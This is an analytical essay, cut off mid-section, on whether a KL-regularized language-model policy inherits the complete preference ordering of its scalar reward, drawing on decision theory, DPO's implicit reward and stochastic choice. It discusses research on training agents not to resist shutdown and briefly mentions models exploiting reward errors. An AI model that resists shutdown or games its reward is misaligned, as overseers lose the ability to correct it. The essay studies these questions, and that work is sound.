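# Whether a complete scalar reward gives a KL-regularized policy complete preferences

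## Complete preferences, scalar rewards and the KL penalty

Developers commonly finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring function gives each answer a single number called the scalar reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective usually also penalizes drift from the starting model, by an amount that depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. The result is a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to each prompt.

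Decision theorists call an agent's preferences complete when, for any two options, the agent either ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good. A scalar reward meets this condition because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another. It is harder to say whether the policy does. A trained model asked ten times to name a new bakery may come up with six different names. The reward function ranks those names, but the model still produces the lower-ranked ones, so it is unclear which name the model prefers, if any.

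*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they do not resist shutdown, because the theorems that predict trouble with shutdown assume complete preferences. Whether reward-based training can produce such agents depends partly on what counts as a trained policy's preferences.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

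The logic of preference usually starts from weak preference, written X ≿ Y, which means that the agent holds X to be at least as good as Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines strict preference and indifference in terms of this relation. An agent strictly prefers X to Y when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not, and is indifferent between them when both hold. Preferences over a set of options are complete if, for every pair X and Y in the set, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.

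Completeness rules out the remaining possibility, a preferential gap, in which neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X holds. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of someone who compares an apple with an orange, prefers neither, and is not indifferent between them. One such pair is enough to make an agent's preferences incomplete. An agent with no strict preference either way lacks a preference, which may be indifference or a gap.

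Indifference and a preferential gap look the same in a single choice. Gustafsson points out that if we relabelled every case of indifference in an agent's complete preferences as a gap, the new preferences would be practically equivalent to the old ones. The completeness axiom therefore has practical content only if some further difference in behaviour separates indifference from a gap.

The usual proposed test for telling a preference gap from indifference is how someone responds to a small improvement. In Joseph Raz's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* retells, a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose she prefers neither, and the lawyer's salary then rises by £500 a year. She strictly prefers this better-paid legal career, called a sweetening, to the original one. If she had been indifferent between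 law and music, she would now prefer law, since an option that beats one of two equals should also beat the other. If she still cannot rank the better-paid legal career against music, she had a preference gap rather than indifference. A souring, an option slightly worse than the original, works the same way in reverse.

If the lack of preference survives the £500, that counts against indifference. But if the £500 produces a preference, there may still be a gap, because a narrow gap may persist with £50 but not with £500. Gustafsson therefore requires only that a gap be insensitive to some sourings or sweetenings, and in his argument he treats a supposed gap that every souring would remove as indifference.

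The test also assumes that indifference is transitive, which has well-known counterexamples. Given a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, a drinker who can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between each cup and the next but clearly prefer the first to the last. Removing one grain is an improvement too small for this drinker to notice, so if it doesn't lead them to choose coffee over tea, that is only weak evidence of a gap. The career case is disputed too. Some philosophers think the two careers are comparable and we merely lack the knowledge to compare them. Others, including John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness, since "at least as good as" has borderline cases, much as "bald" does. A person who is undecided can also behave much like a person with a gap, at least for a while.

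Completeness is also relative to a domain of options. A shopper may have complete preferences over brands of coffee but many gaps in her preferences over careers. A claim that an agent has complete preferences must therefore specify the options. For a language model, these might be outputs to one prompt, outputs to different prompts, courses of action, or lotteries over any of these, and completeness on one domain does not guarantee completeness on another. Even within one domain, an ordinary choice does not require a full ranking. Someone who prefers A to B, C, D and E can choose A without knowing how the other four compare.

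### Why a scalar reward ranks every output

For a fixed prompt, a scalar reward r ranks every output a model could give, with one output ranking at least as high as another when its reward is at least as great. This ordering is transitive, and it is complete because, for any two real numbers, at least one is greater than or equal to the other. Two outputs with the same reward are tied in the way that indifference requires, because adding 0.001 to one reward would break the tie, so the ordering has no gaps. Similarly, Thornley and colleagues note that an agent with incomplete preferences does not maximize the expectation of any real-valued utility function.

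This holds wherever the reward comes from. In training on mathematics or code, it may come from an automatic check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a scoring function that returns a positive reward when an answer is correct and zero otherwise. This also gives a complete ordering, though a coarse one, because all correct answers tie. Where no such check exists, developers can fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to pairwise comparisons. The model gives each output a number and treats the probability that a rater chooses one output over another as a logistic function of the difference between their numbers.

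A fitted scalar reward gives a complete ordering whatever the raters' own preferences are like. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the classical justification for representing preferences by one utility function, takes completeness as an axiom. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training that hardly any of the theorem's conditions hold for the people who label the data. Their preferences drift, depend on framing, are sometimes cyclic, and have many dimensions that the reward reduces to one.

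Rating forms also obscure gaps. The eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models had no tie option, so a rater with a gap between two answers had to favor one. A five-point scale with a tie option is slightly better, but it records a gap and indifference the same way. At best, a gap among raters reaches the reward model as ties or a near-even split of votes, and the model gives the two answers nearly equal scores.

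The ordering that matters for training also covers only outputs to the same prompt. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that subtracting a constant from the reward of every output to a prompt changes neither the predicted comparisons among those outputs nor the resulting policy. If a bakery name scores 3 and a proof written for another prompt scores 2, subtracting 2 from every reward for the bakery prompt reverses their order without changing the trained model.

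### The objective and its optimum

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to output y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference policy, the model from which training starts. For a single prompt, the objective to maximize is

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

E_π[r(y)] is the average reward of the outputs that the policy produces. The divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the sum over outputs of π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), with natural logarithms throughout. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if the policy gives any probability to an output that has zero probability under the reference policy. The positive coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Some papers, including *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), use its inverse, η = 1/β, so the penalty has little effect when η is large. Developers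 have reason to use the penalty because, as Lambert's book explains, the reward is at best a proxy for what they want, and a model that optimizes a proxy without restraint tends to exploit its errors.

The best policy has a closed form, and a short derivation in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) reaches it without calculus. First write the objective as one sum:

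J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Since r(y) equals β·log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β·Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantities π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) are non-negative, but they need not add up to one. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

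J(π) = −β·KL(π‖π*) + β·log Z

The last term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and its score is β·log Z.

The reference probability π_ref(y) is the output's probability before training. The optimal policy multiplies it by exp(r(y)/β), which grows with the reward, and grows faster when β is small. Dividing by Z makes the products sum to one; *Learning When to Think* (2026) writes Z as the average of exp(r/β) over outputs drawn from the reference policy. Two outputs with equal rewards get the same multiplier, so their relative odds stay the same as before training. For example, if the reference model wrote one correct proof nine times as often as another, an optimal policy under a reward based only on correctness does so too, even though both proofs get the same reward.

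A second derivation, with a Lagrange multiplier, shows why the optimum stays random. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. At the optimum, r(y) − β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) therefore has the same value for every output that the reference policy can produce. If one output has a higher reward than another, its penalty for having become more likely is higher by the same amount, so moving a little probability between them would not increase the objective.

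The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces it to the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution of statistical physics and to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007). He adds that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. The formula holds for any finite set of outputs, and for infinite sets if the reward is bounded above.

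### An example with three outputs

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible outputs, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The reference model mostly writes B and seldom writes A. The formula gives these probabilities:

| Output | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.277 | 0.900 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.611 | 0.099 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.112 | 0.001 |

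At β = 1 the products of head start and multiplier are 0.1·e² ≈ 0.739 for A, 0.6·e ≈ 1.631 for B and 0.3 for C, which sum to Z ≈ 2.670. Dividing each product by Z gives the fourth column. Training nearly triples the probability of A, cuts that of C by more than half and barely changes that of B. B is still the most likely output even though A has the higher reward, because B began with six times A's probability and one extra unit of reward multiplies A's odds against B only by e, about 2.7. A overtakes B once β falls below roughly 0.56.

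A policy that always wrote A would score lower than the optimum at both values of β. At β = 1, its reward would be 2 and its penalty log 10, or about 2.303, for a total of −0.303. The untrained reference policy, which has no penalty, scores 0.8, and the optimum scores about 0.982. At β = 0.25, the penalty for always writing A drops to 0.576 and the total rises to 1.424, but the optimum, which still writes B about one time in ten, scores 1.451.

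Making β smaller never removes the randomness entirely, because every output that the reference policy could produce keeps some probability as long as β is above zero and rewards are finite. Kang describes the optimal policy as deliberately retaining probability on lower-reward responses to stay close to the reference. If a fourth output D has a reward of 100 but a reference probability of zero, the optimal policy never produces it, even though the reward ranks D far above A. Any claim that the policy reflects the reward's ordering therefore has to be limited to outputs that the reference policy can produce.

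### Three answers

Kang distinguishes the output that the fitted reward ranks highest from the randomized policy that training on the same reward aims at. In the example, A is the top-ranked output at every value of β, but the optimal policy at β = 1 writes A only 28% of the time. The disagreement is over which of these facts, if either, shows what the agent prefers.

One answer is that the policy inherits the reward's complete ordering, because at the exact optimum anyone who knows π, π_ref and β can recover the reward up to a constant. Another is that random choice shows a missing preference. Thornley and colleagues define preference so that an agent prefers X to Y only if it would choose X over Y every time. By that definition, a policy that sometimes writes A and sometimes B lacks a preference between them. The third answer is that the reward's ordering does not settle the matter, because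 the reward is a tool for training the agent, and the trained agent's preferences may be incomplete even though the reward's ordering is complete.

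## The case that the policy inherits the complete ordering

A reward, a reference policy and a value of β together determine the probability of each output under the optimal KL-regularized policy. Those probabilities are enough to rank every output that the reference policy can produce. On this view, a policy that writes B 61% of the time and A 28% of the time has preferences as definite as those of a policy that always writes the same thing. Its preferences can be read from how often it writes each output, or from how much training changed those frequencies.

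### Recovering the reward from the policy

The optimum is π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Dividing both sides by π_ref(y), taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

The last term is the same for every output to a given prompt, so the term before it, called the implicit reward, ranks those outputs exactly as the reward does. Anyone who can compare the model's probabilities before and after training can recover the ranking.

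*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) built a training method on this identity. Until then, developers who trained on human comparisons usually fitted a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Estimating Z takes a lot of computation because it is a sum over all possible outputs. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels, and the probability that a rater picks one output over another depends only on β and the two policies. This lets developers fit the policy to the comparisons directly. The paper also proves that, under mild assumptions, any given reward differs from some policy's implicit reward only by a constant for each prompt. The optimal policy therefore keeps all the information about how the reward orders the outputs to one prompt.

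The identity is now standard. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) uses it for image generators. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses it to divide a text's implicit reward among its tokens, which is possible because a text's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

For the three-output example at β = 1, log Z is about 0.982, and the numbers are:

| Output | Reward | Reference policy | Optimum | Implicit reward | Score for always writing it |
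|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 | 0.277 | 1.018 | −0.303 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.611 | 0.018 | 0.489 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.112 | −0.982 | −1.204 |

Adding 0.982 to each implicit reward gives back 2, 1 and 0. At β = 0.25 the implicit rewards are 0.549, −0.451 and −1.451, which have the same gaps. An observer who wanted only the order wouldn't need to know β, because β multiplies every log-ratio by the same positive number, but would need the reference policy. At β = 1, B is the most likely output, and the observer could tell that training hardly raised its probability only by comparing it with the starting value of 0.6.

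### Luce's rule and the majority order

Economists and psychologists who study random choice seldom have a reference policy to compare with. They try to infer a ranking from how often someone picks each option from various menus.

We can do the same with the optimal policy by discarding every C and keeping the rest. B then makes up 69% of what remains and A 31%. Optimizing the objective again with C forbidden gives the same split, because the product π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) for A or B does not depend on whether C is available. The policy therefore follows Luce's rule, under which each option has a fixed positive weight and the chooser picks it from any menu in proportion to that weight. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, state the rule's best-known consequence, which is that the ratio between the probabilities of two options is the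 same in every menu that contains both.

These choices define a majority order, in which output x ranks at least as high as y if the policy would pick x at least half the time when choosing between the two. Under Luce's rule, that happens exactly when x's weight is at least as great as y's. The weights are real numbers, so the majority order is complete and transitive.

Majority choice can be intransitive. Someone could pick x over y, y over z and z over x, each 60% of the time. Luce's rule prevents such cycles because the odds multiply along a chain. In the example, the odds are about 2.2 to one for B over A and 2.5 to one for A over C, so the odds for B over C are about 5.4 to one. The policy picks B over A 69% of the time, A over C 71% of the time and B over C 84% of the time, which gives the order B, A, C.

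### When the reference policy reverses the reward's order

The reward's order is A, B, C, so at β = 1 the policy has a complete majority order that differs from the one it was supposed to inherit. Taking the logarithm of an output's weight and multiplying by β gives the quantity that the majority order ranks:

r(y) + β·log π_ref(y)

The reference policy makes B six times as likely as A, which is equivalent to a reward advantage of β·log 6. This outweighs A's extra unit of reward until β falls below 1/log 6, or about 0.56. A's reward is two units higher than C's, and C's advantage under the reference policy is only β·log 3, so A becomes more likely than C once β falls below about 1.82. As β falls from a large value towards zero, the majority order changes from B, C, A, which is the reference policy's order, to B, A, C and then to A, B, C.

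*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats the reference policy as a prior and exp(r/β) as a likelihood, so the optimum is a posterior. A positive test can make a rare disease much more probable but still less probable than a cold. Similarly, the reward is strong evidence for A, but B remains more probable because of its prior. The implicit reward measures the evidence, and the majority order ranks the outputs by their posterior probabilities.

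The training schedule can also change the majority order while the reward stays the same. Developers sometimes pause training, make the current policy the new reference policy and continue. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of exact optimization at β have the same optimum as one round at β/k. Two rounds at β = 1 therefore act like one round at β = 0.5, which is below the point where A and B swap. The policy in the example picks B over A 69% of the time after the first round, but picks A over B 55% of the time after the second.

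GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the reward, the reference model, and the kind and strength of regularizer jointly determine the distribution that training aims at. Anyone who claims that the policy inherits the reward's order must therefore rely on the implicit reward, which raises another problem. Suppose another developer starts from a reference policy that gives A, B and C equal probability, and trains at β = 1 with rewards of about 0.90, 1.69 and 0. The optimum is the same policy as before, with probabilities 0.277, 0.611 and 0.112. The two finished models behave identically on this prompt, but the implicit reward ranks A highest in one and B highest in the other. If preferences depend only on what an agent is now disposed to do, at least one of those rankings is wrong about its model.

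The untrained reference policy raises a similar problem. Its log-ratio to itself is zero for every output, so its implicit reward is the same for all three outputs, even though it produces B six times as often as A. The implicit reward measures what training changed, and an agent's preferences presumably also include any it had before training.

The existence of a policy's implicit reward does not show that training maximized any fixed reward. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that any policy is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, and that during the paper's training procedure this reward changes whenever the policy does. Even a policy with randomly set probabilities would have a complete implicit ranking.

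The majority order has a different weakness, because it depends on how we count outputs. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, extended Luce's model to address its well-known difficulties, the most familiar of which concerns duplicates. Suppose that B is really six wordings of the same answer, each with a reward of 1 and a reference probability of 0.1. A now beats each wording 73% of the time, although the policy still gives B's answer more than twice as often as A's. A therefore ranks first in the majority order if we count exact texts, but second if we count answers. The implicit reward avoids this problem as long as all the wordings have the same reward, because training then multiplies the probability of each wording, and of the whole group, by the same factor.

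### The objective as a complete ranking of policies

We can also treat a whole policy, rather than a single output, as an option. The policy is then a lottery that produces A, B and C with stated probabilities. The training objective J gives each lottery one number, its average reward minus its penalty, so it ranks any two. Lotteries that include an output the reference policy can't produce all score minus infinity and tie for last.

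In this ranking, a mixture of outputs can rank above every output it contains. At β = 1, always writing B, the best single output, scores 0.489. Writing A and B half the time each has an average reward of 1.5 minus a penalty of about 0.714, which gives 0.786. The best mixture of A and B, 31% A and 69% B, scores 0.863, and the optimum over all three outputs scores 0.982. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) explains that the objective is strictly concave, so a mixture of two different policies with finite scores always scores more than the corresponding average of their scores.

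An agent with these preferences over lotteries would violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under that axiom, if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers any lottery that gives some chance of X to the same lottery with Y substituted for X. Suppose we toss a coin and write B if it lands heads, but can write either A or B if it lands tails. Always writing B scores higher than always writing A, so independence requires us to write B on tails as well, which scores 0.489. But writing A on tails scores 0.786.

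Completeness is a separate axiom, and this example does not violate it, because every lottery has a score and we can compare any two scores. Thornley and colleagues note that an agent with incomplete preferences cannot maximize expected utility. But an agent with complete preferences can also fail to maximize it, by violating independence. The randomness of a KL-regularized policy fits complete preferences that violate independence as well as it fits a preferential gap, so the randomness alone does not show that any preference is missing.

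The violation of independence comes entirely from the KL penalty. Under average reward alone, a mixture's score is the average of its parts' scores, so no mixture can beat its best part. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward therefore pushes a policy towards a single outcome, and that the penalty merely opposes this pressure.

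Economists had studied objectives of this kind for decades before anyone used them to train language models. Fudenberg and colleagues call them additive perturbed utility. The chooser picks the probabilities that maximize expected utility minus a cost, where the cost adds up a strictly convex function c of each option's probability. To put J in this form, we can use a lemma in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, which splits the KL penalty into an entropy term and an average log-probability under the reference policy:

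J(π) = Σ π(y)·[r(y) + β·log π_ref(y)] − Σ β·π(y)·log π(y)

The cost function is therefore c(p) = β·p·log p, which yields Luce's rule. The utility is the expression in square brackets, which also determines the majority order. It equals the score of a policy that always writes y, because such a policy has zero entropy. The last column of the table thus gives the majority order at β = 1, with B first, A second and C last.

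Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough set of options, choice probabilities determine the utility and the cost up to a change of scale and some additive terms that do not affect choice. Someone who watched the optimal policy choose from many menus could therefore recover r + β·log π_ref, but could not separate the reward from the reference policy's contribution.

The economist also couldn't tell why the choices were random. Fudenberg and colleagues describe several explanations that fit the same formula. In one, which they trace to Mark Machina, the chooser prefers some lotteries to every sure option and randomizes on purpose. In another, choosing accurately takes effort, and the chooser accepts some errors to reduce that effort. In a third, the chooser is unsure of its own utility function and randomizes as insurance. Luce's rule also has a random-utility explanation, in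 which independent Gumbel-distributed shocks keep changing the options' utilities and the chooser always takes the option with the highest utility at that moment. This last kind of chooser has a complete ranking at every moment, but the ranking changes over time.

Some evidence suggests that people randomize deliberately. In experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva that Fudenberg and colleagues discuss, a large majority of subjects changed their answers when they faced the same choice between lotteries several times in a row, even though the experimenters had told them it would repeat. This happened mostly with hard questions, where neither option was clearly better. But subjects typically explained afterwards that they didn't know which option was best and didn't want to commit to one. A person might say that because she prefers to mix, or because she has no settled preference between the options.

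### Random choice as experimentation

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, worked out when we can attribute random choice to a fixed ranking. Besides people who are indifferent or undecided, they consider someone who knows what she likes best but occasionally tries something else. They call her choice probabilities compatible with experimentation if there is a complete and transitive ranking that meets three conditions:

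- The options that she picks most often from any menu are among the best on that menu.
- If she strictly prefers x to y, she picks x at least as often as y from every menu that contains both.
- If she picks x more often than y from every menu that contains both and from which she sometimes picks y, then she strictly prefers x to y.

If a chooser follows Luce's rule, ranking the options by weight meets these conditions. The chooser is more likely to pick the option with the greater weight from every menu that contains both. So the chooser always picks the heaviest options in a menu most often, and if they consistently pick one option more often than another, that option has the greater weight.

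Ok and Tserenjigmid prove the same for a broader class, weak additive perturbed utility, which also allows a chooser to give some options zero probability. The main idea is that, as at the KL-regularized optimum, any two options with positive probability must have equal utility minus marginal cost. The option with the higher utility must therefore have the higher marginal cost. Because the cost function is strictly convex, marginal cost rises with probability, so that option must also have the higher probability. This is true in every menu, so the ranking by utility meets all three conditions. It is the only complete ranking that does, and it is the majority order.

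The condition excludes some patterns of random choice. Suppose a person picks apples over pears half the time and apples over oranges half the time, but picks pears over oranges 70% of the time. From a bowl of all three, she sometimes picks each fruit, but picks pears more often than oranges. The two even splits would make apples as good as pears and as good as oranges, so pears and oranges would have to be equally good, but she consistently picks pears more often. No complete and transitive ranking fits her choices in the way that experimentation requires, and a KL-regularized optimum can't produce this pattern.

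This is the best support that choice theory gives to the view that the policy's preferences are complete, but Ok and Tserenjigmid describe their tests as necessary, not sufficient, conditions for a given motive. Their test for indifference considers only which probabilities are positive, so a policy that gives every option on every menu some probability also passes that test, with all the outputs tied. The same optimum is thus compatible with both a strict ranking of B, A, C and a three-way tie, which are both complete but disagree about every pair. Ok and Tserenjigmid find it hard to imagine that an agent that picks x over y 99% of the time is indifferent, which suggests that the strict ranking is sometimes more believable. A 69% majority is less persuasive, and anyone who requires a wider margin before inferring a preference will leave some pairs unranked.

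"Experimentation" is also a loose description of what a trained model does. The definition requires only a pattern of frequencies, and a model can write C 11% of the time without testing whether C is good.

### Support, sampling and imperfect training

These orderings cover only outputs that the reference policy can produce. For any other output, the implicit reward would be the logarithm of zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Language models normally give every possible text some positive probability, but a tiny reference probability has much the same practical effect as zero. Kang proves that when rewards are bounded, training can change an output's probability only by a bounded factor. With rewards between 0 and 2 and β = 1, that factor is at most e², or about 7.4. An output that the reference policy produces once in a billion times would still appear less than once in a hundred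 million times after training, even if it had the highest possible reward.

Learning the ordering from samples may also be impossible in practice. Take two outputs with equal reference probabilities and a reward difference of 2, and set β = 0.1. The odds favoring the better output are then e²⁰ to one, or about 485 million to one. An observer who collected a million samples would almost certainly never see the worse output, and couldn't tell how it ranked against a third output that also never appeared. Fudenberg and colleagues cite a remark by Daniel McFadden that a zero probability is empirically indistinguishable from a small positive one. Close comparisons are difficult too. If the rewards differ by 0.001 at the same β, the policy picks the better of the two outputs about 50.25% of the time, and that lead reaches two standard errors only after around 160,000 choices between them.

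Someone with access to the model's log-probabilities would have neither problem, because 0 and −20 are as easy to compare as any other numbers. So the case for inheritance is much stronger if an agent's preferences include facts about its internal probabilities than if they include only its observable choices.

Real training also stops short of the exact optimum, and the objective constrains rare outputs very weakly. Suppose an optimal policy at β = 1 gives some output a probability of one in a million, and a trained policy makes it ten times as likely while reducing all the others in proportion. The objective falls by only about 0.000014, but the output's implicit reward relative to the others rises by log 10, or about 2.3, which is more than the difference between A and C. A training run could therefore come extremely close to the best possible score and still produce a policy whose implicit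 reward, though it orders all outputs completely, badly misorders the rare ones relative to the original reward.

The top of the ranking may be easier to learn than the rest. Kang shows that the expected loss from choosing the fitted reward's top response shrinks exponentially with the number of human comparisons, provided that every candidate reward function has a clear winner for each prompt and some regularity conditions hold. Earlier bounds on the loss for the whole randomized policy shrink only in proportion to one over that number. A developer could therefore have good reason to think the learned reward puts the right response first, but much weaker reason to trust the probabilities the finished policy gives to the other responses.

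For agents that act over several steps, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the log-ratio at each step gives the optimal value of an action, up to a term that depends on the current state. This value includes the rewards and penalties expected later, so an action with a low immediate reward can rank highly because of where it leads. The ranking of actions at any one state is still complete. For whole courses of action in a random environment, a derivation in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) shows that the relation between log-ratios and total reward includes further terms, which reflect how much better or worse events turned out than the agent could expect. Two courses of action with identical log-ratios can therefore have different total rewards because one was luckier.

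A more basic difficulty with the ranking of whole policies is that it reflects the developers' objective. Developers use the penalty to limit how much the model exploits errors in the reward and, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The trained model need not share these reasons for wanting a randomized policy. In the standard implementation, the developers subtract β·(log π(y) − log π_ref(y)) from each output's reward and train the model on the difference. When the trained model answers a user, it computes probabilities for the next token and draws one. It does not need to compute J or compare its policy with others, and the reference model need not even be running.

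We could test for a preference for mixtures more directly by asking the deployed model to choose between writing A for certain and letting a coin flip decide between A and B. Its answer would depend on what it had learned about such questions. We could not predict its answer from the scores of −0.303 and 0.786, because they apply to the original prompt, and the coin question is a different prompt with its own reference probabilities and rewards.

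## The case that random choice shows a missing preference

The implicit reward and the majority order both extract a ranking from a policy's probabilities. Thornley and colleagues instead say that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y, and that it lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them stochastically. By this definition, the optimal policy at β = 1 has no preference between A and B, although the reward is higher for A and the policy picks B over A 69% of the time.

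### Preference as deterministic choice

An appendix to their paper lists other things that people may mean by preferring X to Y, such as feeling happier about the prospect of X, representing X as more rewarding, or judging X to be better. Thornley and colleagues give four reasons for a definition based on behaviour instead:

- Decision theorists, Savage among them, commonly define preference in this way.
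- The word becomes shorthand for what an agent does, which is what matters most when someone tries to shut it down.
- The definition matches what we say about people. We are inclined to say that someone who chooses X 100% of the time prefers it, and that someone who chooses X 60% of the time lacks a preference.
- An agent that lacks a preference, in this sense, between early and late shutdown will not pay to make either more likely, provided that it meets some further conditions.

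The first two reasons support any definition of preference in terms of choice, including one that counts choosing an option 51% of the time as a preference. The comparison with people supports a threshold somewhere above 60% but doesn't show that it should be 100%. The case for requiring certainty therefore depends mainly on the last reason, which Thornley and colleagues call the most important. It concerns agents that choose some things at random and other things reliably.

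### Indifference among all outputs

A KL-regularized optimal policy gives some probability to every output the reference policy can produce, so it never chooses one with certainty. With equal reference probabilities, β = 1 and a reward difference of 10, the policy picks the better output about 22,000 times as often as the worse one, but by the strict definition it still lacks a preference between them.

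Such a policy has no preferential gaps by the sweetening test, though one might expect it to have many. A lack of preference counts as a gap only if it persists after at least one sweetening or souring. A sweetening of A must be strictly preferred to A, and this policy doesn't strictly prefer any output it can produce to any other, so there are no sweetenings or sourings to test. The policy therefore counts as indifferent among all the outputs it can produce, and its preferences are complete only because they rank those outputs equally.

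Ok and Tserenjigmid reach the same conclusion with a test that doesn't involve sweetening an option. Following earlier work by Eliaz and Ok, they call two options indifferent when the agent's strict preferences between each of them and every third option are the same. They call two options incomparable when the agent strictly prefers neither but those preferences differ for some third option. They prove that if an agent's random choices come from maximizing a preference relation of this kind, the choices determine that relation uniquely. For the KL-regularized optimum, no output is strictly preferred to any other, so all outputs count as indifferent.

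They do not recommend taking this result literally. They think it is a stretch to conclude that all choice rules that give every option a positive probability model the same type of behaviour. They attribute an agent's choice of y to a mistake or a passing mood when the agent picks x over y 99% of the time.

An agent shows a gap under the strict definition only if it makes at least one choice with certainty. In another of the paper's examples, an agent chooses evenly between x and y, and evenly between x and z, but always chooses y over z. Indifference can't explain this, because an agent indifferent between x and y and between x and z would also be indifferent between y and z. The optimal policy can produce the two random choices but not the certain one.

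The policy does make some choices with certainty if we include outputs that the reference policy cannot produce. It always picks A, B or C over such an output, D, even when D has a reward of 100. This adds a second level to the ranking, with every possible output above every impossible one, but it leaves no gap, since A, B and C all beat D. The reference policy alone determines which outputs belong to which level.

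Thornley and colleagues reject this kind of randomness for their own purposes. Some reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each action, and a softmax could turn those estimates into a random policy by making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its estimated value. They explain in a footnote that this wouldn't work for them because they want the probability of some actions to fall to zero. Accurate estimates of different values differ by finite amounts, so a softmax always leaves each action some non-negligible probability. The KL-regularized optimum is also a softmax, applied to r(y)/β + log π_ref(y), and has the same defect.

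The defect also undermines their main reason for the definition. To get from random choice to an agent that allows shutdown, they assume that an agent without a preference between two lotteries will *disprefer* giving something up to shift probability between them, and that it never chooses an option it disprefers. A policy without strict preferences disprefers nothing, so it would sometimes give something up to shift probability. Their paper mentions penalizing divergence from a random reference policy as a training method to compare with their own. This penalty would help keep an agent's choice between early and late shutdown random, but it would also keep some probability on any wasteful action the reference policy sometimes takes.

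### Greedy decoding

The strict definition also has the odd consequence that changing the software that runs a model can change all its preferences. Developers can have the software sample from the policy's probabilities or use greedy selection, which always returns the most likely option. Under greedy selection, the optimal policy at β = 1 picks B over A, A over C and B over C every time. The weights that made it indifferent among all three outputs now give it a strict and complete order of B, A, C. At β = 0.25 the order is A, B, C. Even two outputs with equal weights would be ranked if the software always broke ties the same way.

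Greedy decoding picks the most likely next token at each step, so it can miss the most likely whole text. Suppose one opening word has probability 0.6 and leads to two equally likely answers, while another has probability 0.4 and leads to only one. Greedy decoding starts with the first word and returns an answer with probability 0.3, even though the other word leads to an answer with probability 0.4. The resulting order is still deterministic, but it no longer matches the majority order.

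Sampling temperature covers the range between these extremes. If we sample whole outputs at temperature T, we raise each probability to the power 1/T and rescale. At T = 0.5 this squares all the odds, so the policy trained at β = 1 picks B over A 83% of the time instead of 69%, and A over C 86% instead of 71%. Lowering the temperature makes choices more reliable without changing the majority order.

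Under this definition, one sampling setting makes the model indifferent between all options, and another leaves it indifferent between none. Anyone who attributes preferences to the trained model itself therefore has reason to doubt the definition. Someone who treats the deployed system, including its sampling software, as the agent can accept this result, because two systems that behave differently may have different preferences.

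### Lowering the bar from certainty to 75%

An obvious fix is to count a sufficiently reliable choice as a preference. Thornley and colleagues already do something like this. They treat conventionally trained agents in a small gridworld as having a preference because the agents choose the longer of two runs with probability "near-1". The average entropy of those choices is 0.199 bits, which corresponds to a split of about 97 to 3. They also count agents as "fairly neutral" when the entropy stays above 0.5 bits, which allows splits as uneven as 89 to 11. In practice, then, their threshold for a preference lies somewhere between 89% and 97%.

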